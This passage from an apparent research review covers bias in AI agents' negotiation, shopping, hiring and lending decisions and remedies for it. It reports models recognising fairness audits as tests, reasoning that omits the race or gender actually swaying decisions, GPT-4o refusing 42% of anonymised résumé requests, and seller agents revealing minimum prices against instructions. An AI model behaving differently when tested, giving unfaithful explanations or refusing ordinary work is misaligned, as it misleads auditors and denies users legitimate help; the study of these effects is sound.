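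The 91% mostly reflects weak selling, so it is not a good reason for a firm to choose Qwen3-Max as its purchasing agent. When Qwen3-Max bought from the other two flagship models, it got only about 60% of the gains, and when it sold to them, it kept 27%.

The 90% figure given earlier for prompted patience covers only the variation that the study could explain. The four factors in that analysis, which did not include the provider, explained just 15% of all the variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the differences between individual deals. Prompted patience has a large effect on the average split but is a poor guide to any single deal.

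People are not perfectly rational either, so *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared models with humans in the same negotiation. The asking price for a house was $240,000. The buyer valued it at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. Human pairs typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two valuations. The median price was $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano and $226,300 for o4-mini. It was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, so with those two models the seller typically gained nothing from the sale.

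These prices were low, whereas anchoring on the asking price would have pushed them up. One likely reason is that sellers run by three of the four models often revealed their minimum price, against their instructions. The models also took little account of bargaining power. GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios that included details of the house, even though the researchers varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. All four models are small, so flagship models may do better.

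### Marketing claims

A seller can also influence a shopping agent through the wording of a listing. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two nearly identical products at the same price and added a sentence to one listing. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. This increase is the sentence's price-equivalent.

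The table gives price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0.0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the other listing says 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

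For GPT-4o, the experts' recommendation offset a price difference of about $26 on a $130 pair of headphones. This isn't necessarily an error, because experts' opinions and sales figures can be evidence of quality. When the researchers attached the audio experts' recommendation to a coffee machine, it was worth only 1.9%.

The last row shows a clearer mistake, a framing effect, since both listings state the same fact. But GPT-4o treated "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" alike, so not every change of wording affected it.

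Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the agents do not simply copy the human response. Their main example is scarcity, a classic sales tactic with people, which was worth 2% or less for every model whose result they could interpret. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scarce product only 19% of the time. No human shoppers did the same task, so the comparison relies on earlier research on persuasion, and the main test used only one sentence about scarcity.

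A claim's price-equivalent is roughly its effect on a model's choices divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so it can be low even when the claim influences the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacts strongly to price, so a small surcharge was enough to cancel the effect of the experts' recommendation. When prices were equal, it still chose the recommended product at least three quarters of the time.

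The order of the products mattered too. GPT-4o chose the first product listed in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. For highly price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, but for GPT-4o mini it was worth 14%. A shopping platform controls this order and could profit from it.

### Which errors come from people?

The evidence for inheritance is strongest for anchoring, because models show it before post-training. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small models 100 factual questions, each with nine possible numerical answers. Before each question, they put a low or high number in a sentence about a slot machine. In a comparison prompt, they replaced the number with a row of Xs. The number had nothing to do with the question, so it gave the model no good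 reason to change its answer.

| Model | Shift after low number | Shift after high number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before post-training | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before post-training | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | −6.3% | +2.3% |

The shifts are percentages of the range of possible answers. On a question with options from 15 to 49 days, a 13.4% shift is about four and a half days. Anchoring was already present before post-training, which strengthened it in Qwen and had mixed effects in Llama.

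Even this doesn't prove that the models copied a human mistake. In ordinary text, a number that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and a model that learned this pattern might shift its answers towards numbers in its prompt even if its training text contained no examples of bad judgement.

Kraishan tested six human biases and found that only anchoring moved models' answers in the human direction. If models simply absorbed human judgement, they should have repeated the other well-known errors too. Instead, framing reliably moved answers the opposite way. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (the habit of putting more money into a failing project because of what one has already spent) also leaned the opposite way, though less reliably. The sixth bias, a tendency to overrate whatever comes to mind easily, was absent.

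A reversed bias is still an error, because an irrelevant detail changes the answer, but it can't be a simple copy of the human bias. Post-training may have taught the models to avoid well-known biases and overcorrected, as some researchers suspect happened with names in hiring. Tests of finished models cannot confirm this. The effect of framing also depends on the task, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the positively worded product in the shopping test.

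The fairly even splits in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* may not reflect a human sense of fairness, because an agent that took too little account of patience would produce much the same pattern. The small models in the house sale also did not split the gains evenly. The differences between providers are even harder to trace to human text, because all of them use it. If that text made models favour buyers, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models should lean the same way. The study suggests training data, grading criteria and safety tuning as possible causes, but its design could not separate them.

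Some of the effects, such as those of the discount factors, come from the prompt and are not inherited. The negotiation format also mattered. When GPT-5-mini's agents could exchange numbers but not messages, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%.

The preference for the first product has no clear human source either. GPT-4o tended to prefer the first of two products, whereas the hiring models that Roy and colleagues tested treated the stronger résumé more favourably when it came second. A single habit learned from people would not easily explain both results.

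## Do test results carry over to agents at work?

Test results carry over only in part. An audit measures how one model answers one kind of question about one set of invented people, and changing any of these can change the result. Agents at work remember their users, operate other software, consult other agents and sometimes screen the same person for many employers. Few studies have tested these conditions, and most that have are simulations.

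### Why audits disagree

Some audits of language models have found penalties for minority applicants, while others with the same basic design have found advantages. The audits usually differ in models, résumés, names and questions all at once, so comparing two of them can't show which difference mattered. In a benchmark on charitable aid, Lukk found that the question format might be responsible. The same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

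Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care) in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. In each field they put 40 names on the same 12 profiles, so every profile appeared under male and female White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

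The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants. The plausible range was from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often, well below the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

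This does not fully explain the charity result. Lukk's rankings did not allow ties, and forcing a model to rank identical applications may itself create differences. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran the original charity appeals through their five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. In the rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not enough to show which effect is really larger. Roy and colleagues found that the stronger of two résumés did better when it came second, so a tester has to rotate the order rather than subtract a fixed bonus for first place.

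Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their study that could easily produce a false alarm in other studies. In a smaller test with reworded instructions, the models seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower than White ones, but the Black names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

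### What the study could have missed

Finding no significant gap rules out only gaps that the study was precise enough to detect. By the usual standard, a study should detect a real effect four times out of five, which requires an effect of about this size:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The smallest effect the study could detect was about half a percentage point for hiring decisions and 0.06 points on the five-point scale for hiring ratings. The rankings were less precise, with a smallest detectable effect of 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage. The study would most likely have missed a bias of 0.1 places in triage, which would push patients from one group down one place in one list out of ten. In hiring, the researchers collected rankings of another 12,000 applications, which lowered the smallest detectable effect to 0.07 places.

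These limits apply to the five models, short prompts and 12 profiles per field in the study. Most of the models answered without reasoning first. The study therefore gives good evidence that current models can treat names almost equally in simple decisions, but it did not test accents, dialects or photographs.

### Models that recognise a test

The models ranked four applications equally every time when the only difference was names that suggested different races. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't indicate that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, whether the difference was race or a hobby. Because the test is so easy to recognise, its results are almost no evidence of how a model would rank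 ordinary applicants.

The researchers disguised other rankings by using applications of different quality. Models described only 2% of these rankings, and none of the single applications, as fairness tests. But when a multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, they chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings. They also chose it for 74% of rankings with no racial difference, so the high rate was largely due to listing the option.

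The result for single applications is somewhat reassuring about audits that showed models one applicant at a time, such as the one by Gao and colleagues. The reassurance is limited because a model's stated guess about a request may not reflect everything that affects its answer.

### What a name signals

People also infer more than race from names. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) asked ten volunteers to judge 30 names from its audit without résumés. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also judged Black-associated names to be lower class in 56% of ratings, but never did so for White-associated names, and they found the Black-associated names less familiar. They judged people with Hispanic-associated names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings.

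A gap between names could therefore reflect a reaction to race, class, familiarity or assumed immigrant status. Any of these can harm the applicant, but they lead to different predictions. For example, a model that reacts to class might treat a Black applicant with an upper-class name well and mark down a White applicant whose name suggests poverty. The researchers recruited only ten volunteers, but four language models also identified the intended race for every name.

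### Noise that looks like bias

*AgentFairBench* contains 48 short profiles for hiring, lending and triage, none of which mentions a name, age or pronoun. Each profile goes to a model six times, with a White, Black and Hispanic name of each sex. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and from Llama 3.1 8B. A model may score the same profile differently on two runs, so they repeated the requests to measure this variation.

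In an early draft, they divided the average spread among the six names by the average difference between two runs of the same request. The answer was about 2.4, which they took for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six scores are usually further apart than two scores, even when every score comes from the same process. Suppose a model's score for a file falls at random anywhere between 70 and 80. Two runs will differ by 3.3 points on average, while six runs will span 7.1 points, or 2.14 times as much. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the figures are:

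average difference between two runs = 1.128σ

average spread among six runs = 2.534σ

ratio = 2.534 ÷ 1.128 ≈ 2.25

So nearly all of the apparent bias was noise. The same problem affects yes-or-no decisions. If a model has a random 10% chance of approving a file, two runs on the same file will disagree 18% of the time, and six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. An audit that counts how often six names don't all get the same answer will therefore make an erratic model look biased.

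The solution is to compare the spread among six names with the spread among six equally noisy runs. In the 23 comparisons with a reliable noise estimate, the spread among names was typically 0.88 times the spread among runs, so the names usually added no visible spread.

Even when the spread in scores looks normal, there can be a small bias if the same group repeatedly does worse. Morla and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the six name labels within each profile 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. In four of 34 comparisons, the real groups differed more than shuffling usually produced. All four were in hiring, two for Sonnet, one for Fable and one for Llama. White male names scored lowest in each, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced White male names in 50% of decisions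 and Black female names in 64.6%, a difference of seven decisions out of 48.

It is clearer that the groups differ than which group comes lowest. The shuffling test does not identify which group differs from the others, and a fifth comparison, which narrowly missed significance, put Black men lowest by a wider margin. The volunteers also found the White male names harder to pronounce than most. White men were still lowest in three of the four comparisons after everyone called Schroeder, the surname in the hardest name, was removed.

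The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones in hiring, a gap that missed their threshold for significance. This gap is about 1.2% of the width of the 1-to-5 scale, not much smaller than the gaps in *AgentFairBench*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because Vohra and Ravikiran used profiles from *AgentFairBench*.

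### Beyond a single decision

Despite its name, *AgentFairBench* tested single calls to a model, not agents that work through several steps. Its conditions differ by a sentence or two in the prompt. In the "panel" condition, one model simulates a debate between an advocate and a sceptic within one reply. In the condition meant to represent tools, the model can request more information but never receives any. Bias didn't grow steadily from the simplest condition to the most elaborate, but the study can't show what happens when an agent searches a database, writes notes and acts on them later.

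The form of the final decision seems to matter little. Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit some hiring decisions as software commands, as an agent would, and found no clear gap between Black and White applicants. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) used multi-step tasks, but gave the demographic identity to the agent itself. DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game fell by up to 26.2%, although the identity had nothing to do with the game. This result is a reason for caution about agents that imitate their principals, but it is weak evidence of how an agent treats applicants.

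Personal agents also make many small choices that audits of hiring and lending don't cover. Alexander and colleagues collected 506 cases, which covered all 17 areas of daily life in an American time-use survey. In one case, only 25% of "very conservative" personas filled in the census online, while all the other personas did. In nearly half the cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice. If an agent assumes that a Native American user prefers informal channels, it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, and the user would have fewer records to support a later complaint.

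Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in the same order as GPT-5.4 in more than 92% of the 306 retested cases, so the order is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.4. However, the retest used the same invented personas, so any accidental differences between their personalities would have carried over too.

People were unreliable at spotting which cases mattered. The researchers asked 500 American adults to choose which of two cases needed review more urgently, and on repeated pairs they agreed only 52.9% of the time. Some objected to a pattern because it contradicted a stereotype, and accepted others because they seemed realistic. A human reviewer could also approve an agent's biased choices because they seem realistic.

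### Memory

Audits normally start with an empty memory, while a personal agent may have months of conversation to draw on. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes how such a record grows. A user mentions changing shifts, and the agent saves this and brings it up in a later session. The user confirms it and adds another detail, which the agent also saves. An agent can infer a user's age or sex from details like these and adjust its answers. A woman who never mentioned her sex could then get the lower salary advice that Born and colleagues found.

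Memory can also preserve a user's prejudices. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges with agents built on six models and three memory systems. They rewrote some of the user's questions to include prejudiced remarks, such as blaming a setback at work on a particular group. After every 20 exchanges, they had the agents make decisions about people who differed only in a trait such as race or age. Differences in how the agents treated the groups grew over time, and remarks about one kind of group also affected decisions about others. The experiment shows that memory can spread prejudice, but because the researchers planted the remarks, it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

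Even harmless memories can affect an agent's unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks that required choosing settings in a software tool. In one scenario, the agent had a stored memory that its user liked to skim novels, which could lead it to run a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. With memories of this kind, the models changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

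Those rates are a worst case because the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. They also did not study social groups. But pricing and hiring agents have settings too, and a manager's private thrift or impatience could influence a discount limit or the depth of a background check even if nobody asked for that.

### Several agents deciding together

A group of agents might correct its members' biases or reinforce them. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) arranged four agents in a chain. Each agent read the earlier agents' reasoning and divided its preference among three people of different ages, sexes and races. The preferences became more uneven along the chain, and the systems tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. The main measure reflects only how uneven the preferences are, so it would rise whichever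 person the agents favoured. The experiment also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 teams of three models with the individual models in each team. The teams discussed a person's record until they agreed or had completed five rounds. Some teams judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others judged whether a bank customer was a credit risk. The table shows three of the income teams. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points. The last two columns are for two ways of organising the discussion.

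| Team members and their own gaps | Team gap, first format | Team gap, second format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.8), Mistral Nemo (11.5) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.5), GPT-4.1 Mini (10.8), GPT-4.1 (10.9) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Grok 4 (15.8), Claude Sonnet 4 (8.0) | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first team was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its members. The income test covered only 488 people, so mistakes about fewer than ten of them could explain the first team's increase. Across the wider set of comparisons, the typical team's accuracy gap was 3% smaller than a single member's on income and 8% smaller on credit. But in one in twenty comparisons, the team's gap was at least 38% larger on income and 45% larger on credit.

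In extreme cases, the gap grew up to tenfold on some measures. If it was close to zero at first, the final gap could still be small. But a bank that had tested each model separately would not know whether its team of models was one of the better or worse ones.

### One model for many employers

When many employers screen applicants with the same software, researchers call the situation algorithmic monoculture.

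*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) mathematically models firms that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate, using either their own judgement or a more accurate ranking that they share. In this model, the shared ranking can leave the firms with weaker staff overall.

An invented example with two firms shows how. Suppose the shared ranking's first choice is a good hire 80% of the time and its second choice 60%. Each firm hires one of them, so the firms average 70%. If the firms use their own judgement instead, each firm's first choice is a good hire only 75% of the time and its second choice 55%. But their first choices usually differ, so suppose the firm that picks second still gets its first choice 90% of the time. It then makes a good hire at least 70% of the time, and the two firms average more than 72%.

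*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later model in which a shared algorithm makes firms worse off but can make the average applicant better off. Even if the average applicant gains, a few people may be rejected everywhere, which *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls outcome homogenization. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites an argument that large-scale exclusion of this kind is unfair even when the algorithm is accurate overall.

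*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real employers. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a scoring model for each position compared their play with that of current employees. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of the applicants for a position, and employers usually rejected those applicants.

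Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had carried an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The difference is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt that person's chances at several employers.

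Shared software may not be the whole explanation, because separate employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability. They point out that in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, rejections by different employers looked independent. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, so that experiment had few weak applicants for everyone to reject.

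In a simulation with 939 of the real applicants, at least 11% of the company's models would have recommended even the least successful applicant. But people tend to apply for similar jobs. If they kept to jobs related to their earlier applications, they would have to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

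The same records show that a test of the whole system can miss bias in individual positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidelines call for a closer look when the ratio is below 0.8. In 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

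None of these employers used language models to screen, so the records can't show how often language models would reject the same person everywhere. Companies that use the same language model may give it different instructions, which would make their decisions less alike. If their instructions are similar, the model could react to an applicant's name in the same way at one employer after another, even if that reaction looks like random noise in a single audit.

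## What reduces inherited bias, and at what cost?

The remedies with the best results so far change what a model predicts or how it represents people internally. Changing what the hospital risk score predicts removed most of its measured bias, and editing the internal representations of several open language models nearly closed their race and gender gaps in hiring. Instructions to be fair take almost no effort but often fail, and hiding names leaves other clues in place. Human reviewers sometimes correct a biased model's decisions, but they can also copy them.

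### Correcting the records

A developer can try to remove bias from the records before training a scoring model. One method, reweighting, makes some records count more than others. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 450 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B, although each group had 500 qualified people. A standard version of reweighting counts each person hired from group B as 1.14 people and each person hired from group A as 0.89. It also gives rejected applicants from group B less weight and those from group A more, so that both groups have a weighted hiring rate of 40%.

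These weights don't fix the model. Because the model also uses qualifications, it still gives qualified people a score of 0.77 in group A and 0.65 in group B, and all 500 interview places still go to group A. The weights balanced the totals partly by raising the scores of unqualified people in group B. Reweighting the qualified applicants separately would give them a score of 0.70 in both groups, but that requires a trustworthy record of who was qualified.

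The alternative is to train the model to predict something else. In the hospital case, this had little downside, because models trained to predict health were worse at predicting spending, but the programme existed to help sick patients. Changing the label addresses the cause directly when the label is at fault, but the records must contain a better measure.

### Fairness constraints and the choice of errors

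A developer can also leave the records alone and change what training rewards. A fairness constraint adds a penalty for a gap between groups:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. As the developer raises λ, the gap shrinks and the predictions usually fit the labels less well. The penalty can counteract biased labels and proxies even if nobody has identified the feature responsible for the bias, but the developer needs to know each person's group during training.

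The formula doesn't specify which gap to shrink. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues distinguish at least six kinds of fairness, some of which conflict. The best-known conflict is between equal error rates and predictions that mean the same thing for both groups.

Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 100 applicants (50%) could do it well, and in group B, 40 (20%) could. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The table shows three ways a model could recommend applicants, with the figure for group A first.

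| What differs between the groups | Capable people recommended | Unsuited people recommended | Recommendations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of unsuited people | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
| Meaning of a recommendation | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% |
| Treatment of capable people | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 80% |

If recommended people are equally likely to be capable in both groups, and the model recommends the same share of capable people from each, it recommends 20 of the 100 unsuited people in group A but only 8 of the 160 in group B. Equalising both error rates means recommending 32 capable and 32 unsuited people from group B, which would give an employer who noticed a reason to distrust recommendations for that group. The model can avoid both problems only by passing over 80 of the 100 capable people in group A.

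Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind these figures. If p is the base rate and v is the share of recommendations that are right:

unsuited people recommended = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × capable people recommended

Here "recommended" means the share of each kind of person that gets a recommendation. The right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. When p differs between groups, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ.

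Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that predicts whether an American defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Even if a high-risk rating had meant exactly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and the same share of reoffenders in each group had been rated high-risk, this difference would have made Black defendants who did not reoffend 1.6 times as likely as their White counterparts to be rated high-risk. COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders high-risk, which pushed the ratio higher.

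Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being capable, whichever group a person belongs to, and likewise for every other score. The average score in each group then equals its base rate. If capable people have an average score of x and unsuited people an average of y:

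p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless the model is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This limit applies to human interviewers as well as software.

Whoever deploys the system therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. It is reasonable to base that choice on who is harmed by each mistake. In hiring, a missed recommendation harms a capable applicant, which is a reason to recommend capable applicants at equal rates across groups. In a bail decision, a false alarm can keep a harmless person in jail, which is a reason to equalise false alarm rates across groups.

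Before making that choice, a developer should check whether the base rates really differ, because the measured rates come from the labels. In the hiring example, the groups were equally qualified, and only the managers' decisions made their base rates look different. With a better label, the base rates would be equal and the conflict would disappear.

### Post-training

Developers rely mainly on post-training to reduce inherited bias in language models. The hiring audits described earlier suggested that post-training had overcorrected old prejudices, but they did not compare models before and after it. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten such pairs of models, using invented candidates for 177 occupations. The profiles explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability.

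The table shows how much more or less often the models selected a candidate with each trait than an otherwise identical candidate without it. The percentages are approximate because they come from the relative changes that Wang and colleagues report.

| Trait | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black | 2% more often | 10% more often |
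| Disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |

This is the best evidence so far that post-training causes the preference for women and Black candidates. But the models almost ignored qualifications before post-training, so they could hardly have shown a strong preference of any kind. Post-training multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5, the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five, and the disability penalty by 2.5. Relative to qualifications, the disability penalty shrank and the two advantages grew a little.

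In past field experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. Across all the post-trained models in the study, disabled applicants received 6% fewer. When profiles listed no work experience, post-training made the models harsher on women, Black people and disabled people, so its effect depends on what the application contains.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disability did worst because developers pay it less attention. They examined the safety examples used to post-train Olmo-3, a model with public training data. Examples that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. Adding more of them might help, but the researchers did not retrain the model to test this.

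### Hiding names and other cues

Employers that can't retrain a model can still control its input. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format on a scale of 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, almost the whole gap disappeared.

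The design guaranteed this result because, without the name, the man's résumé and the woman's are the same text. Any remaining difference in their scores is noise. The models still scored 17% of these identical pairs differently. Real men and women write different résumés, so the experiment can't show how much bias would remain after removing their names.

Blinding also created an unexpected practical problem, as GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because the placeholder set off the model's safety filter.

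Deleting a protected trait from a résumé still leaves many proxies for it. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 neutral résumés and made 4,000 versions for four ethnicities and two genders in Singapore, using languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities instead of names. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that guesses based mainly on languages scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy.

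An employer can easily remove the list of languages an applicant speaks, but some jobs require them. In German, a job title usually reveals gender: a male engineer is an "Ingenieur" and a female engineer an "Ingenieurin". *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) notes that most research on hiring bias uses English, where grammar reveals much less. Blinding may therefore look more effective in published tests than it would be in other languages.

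Hiding traits also makes bias harder to measure. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers (2026) later studied the portal in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* and had to infer many users' gender from first names. An employer can avoid this problem by keeping the information for auditors and hiding it from the model and the recruiters.

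### Telling the model to be fair

Writing instructions takes minutes and requires no access to the model. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, which told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The women's advantage fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models on real IT résumés, changing the names to signal a Black or White man or woman.

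The instructions seemed to work in a simple test, where the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta.

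Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and the race gaps were generally larger. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted phrases on Meta's page that welcomed people of all backgrounds and might have encouraged these preferences.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta test. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, and create a gap later by changing one sentence about how selective to be.

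Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, but the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer who checked only the explanations would have missed the bias.

Mortgage decisions show the same unreliability, but with bias in the opposite direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that the models they tested denied more loans in minority neighbourhoods, then repeated the test with three anti-bias instructions. The table gives each model's average denial gap, in percentage points, for two of these instructions.

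| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B but slightly widened it for Qwen. The third instruction, to be fair and obey the law on equal credit, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The examiner role raised Mistral-7B's gap from 0.6 to 1.8 points.

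The instructions also made some explanations vaguer. When told to obey the law, Qwen gave "other" as a reason in 68.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, up from 61.1% without the instruction. For the matched White neighbourhoods, the share fell from 46.2% to 41.7%. The researchers did not use the chat format each model had learned in post-training, so these small models may have followed the instructions less well than they could have.

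Asking models for reasons doesn't reliably help either. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking for reasons nor including a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced gender gaps in models from around 2023. Asking for reasons also made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people, depending on the rest of the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may even increase bias.

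### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks concluded that it is safer to stop a model from using race and gender than to ask it not to. The numbers that represent each token inside the model are called activations, and some of their variation tracks the applicant's race or gender. The edit removes that part in four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
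2. Subtract one group's average from the other's to get the direction in which they differ. Divide each number by how much it normally varies, then scale the result to a length of 1.
3. Find the point halfway between the two groups along this direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move the activations for every token to the halfway point along the direction, and leave everything else unchanged.

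The same steps apply to gender. If v is the list of activations, u the direction and b the halfway point:

edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

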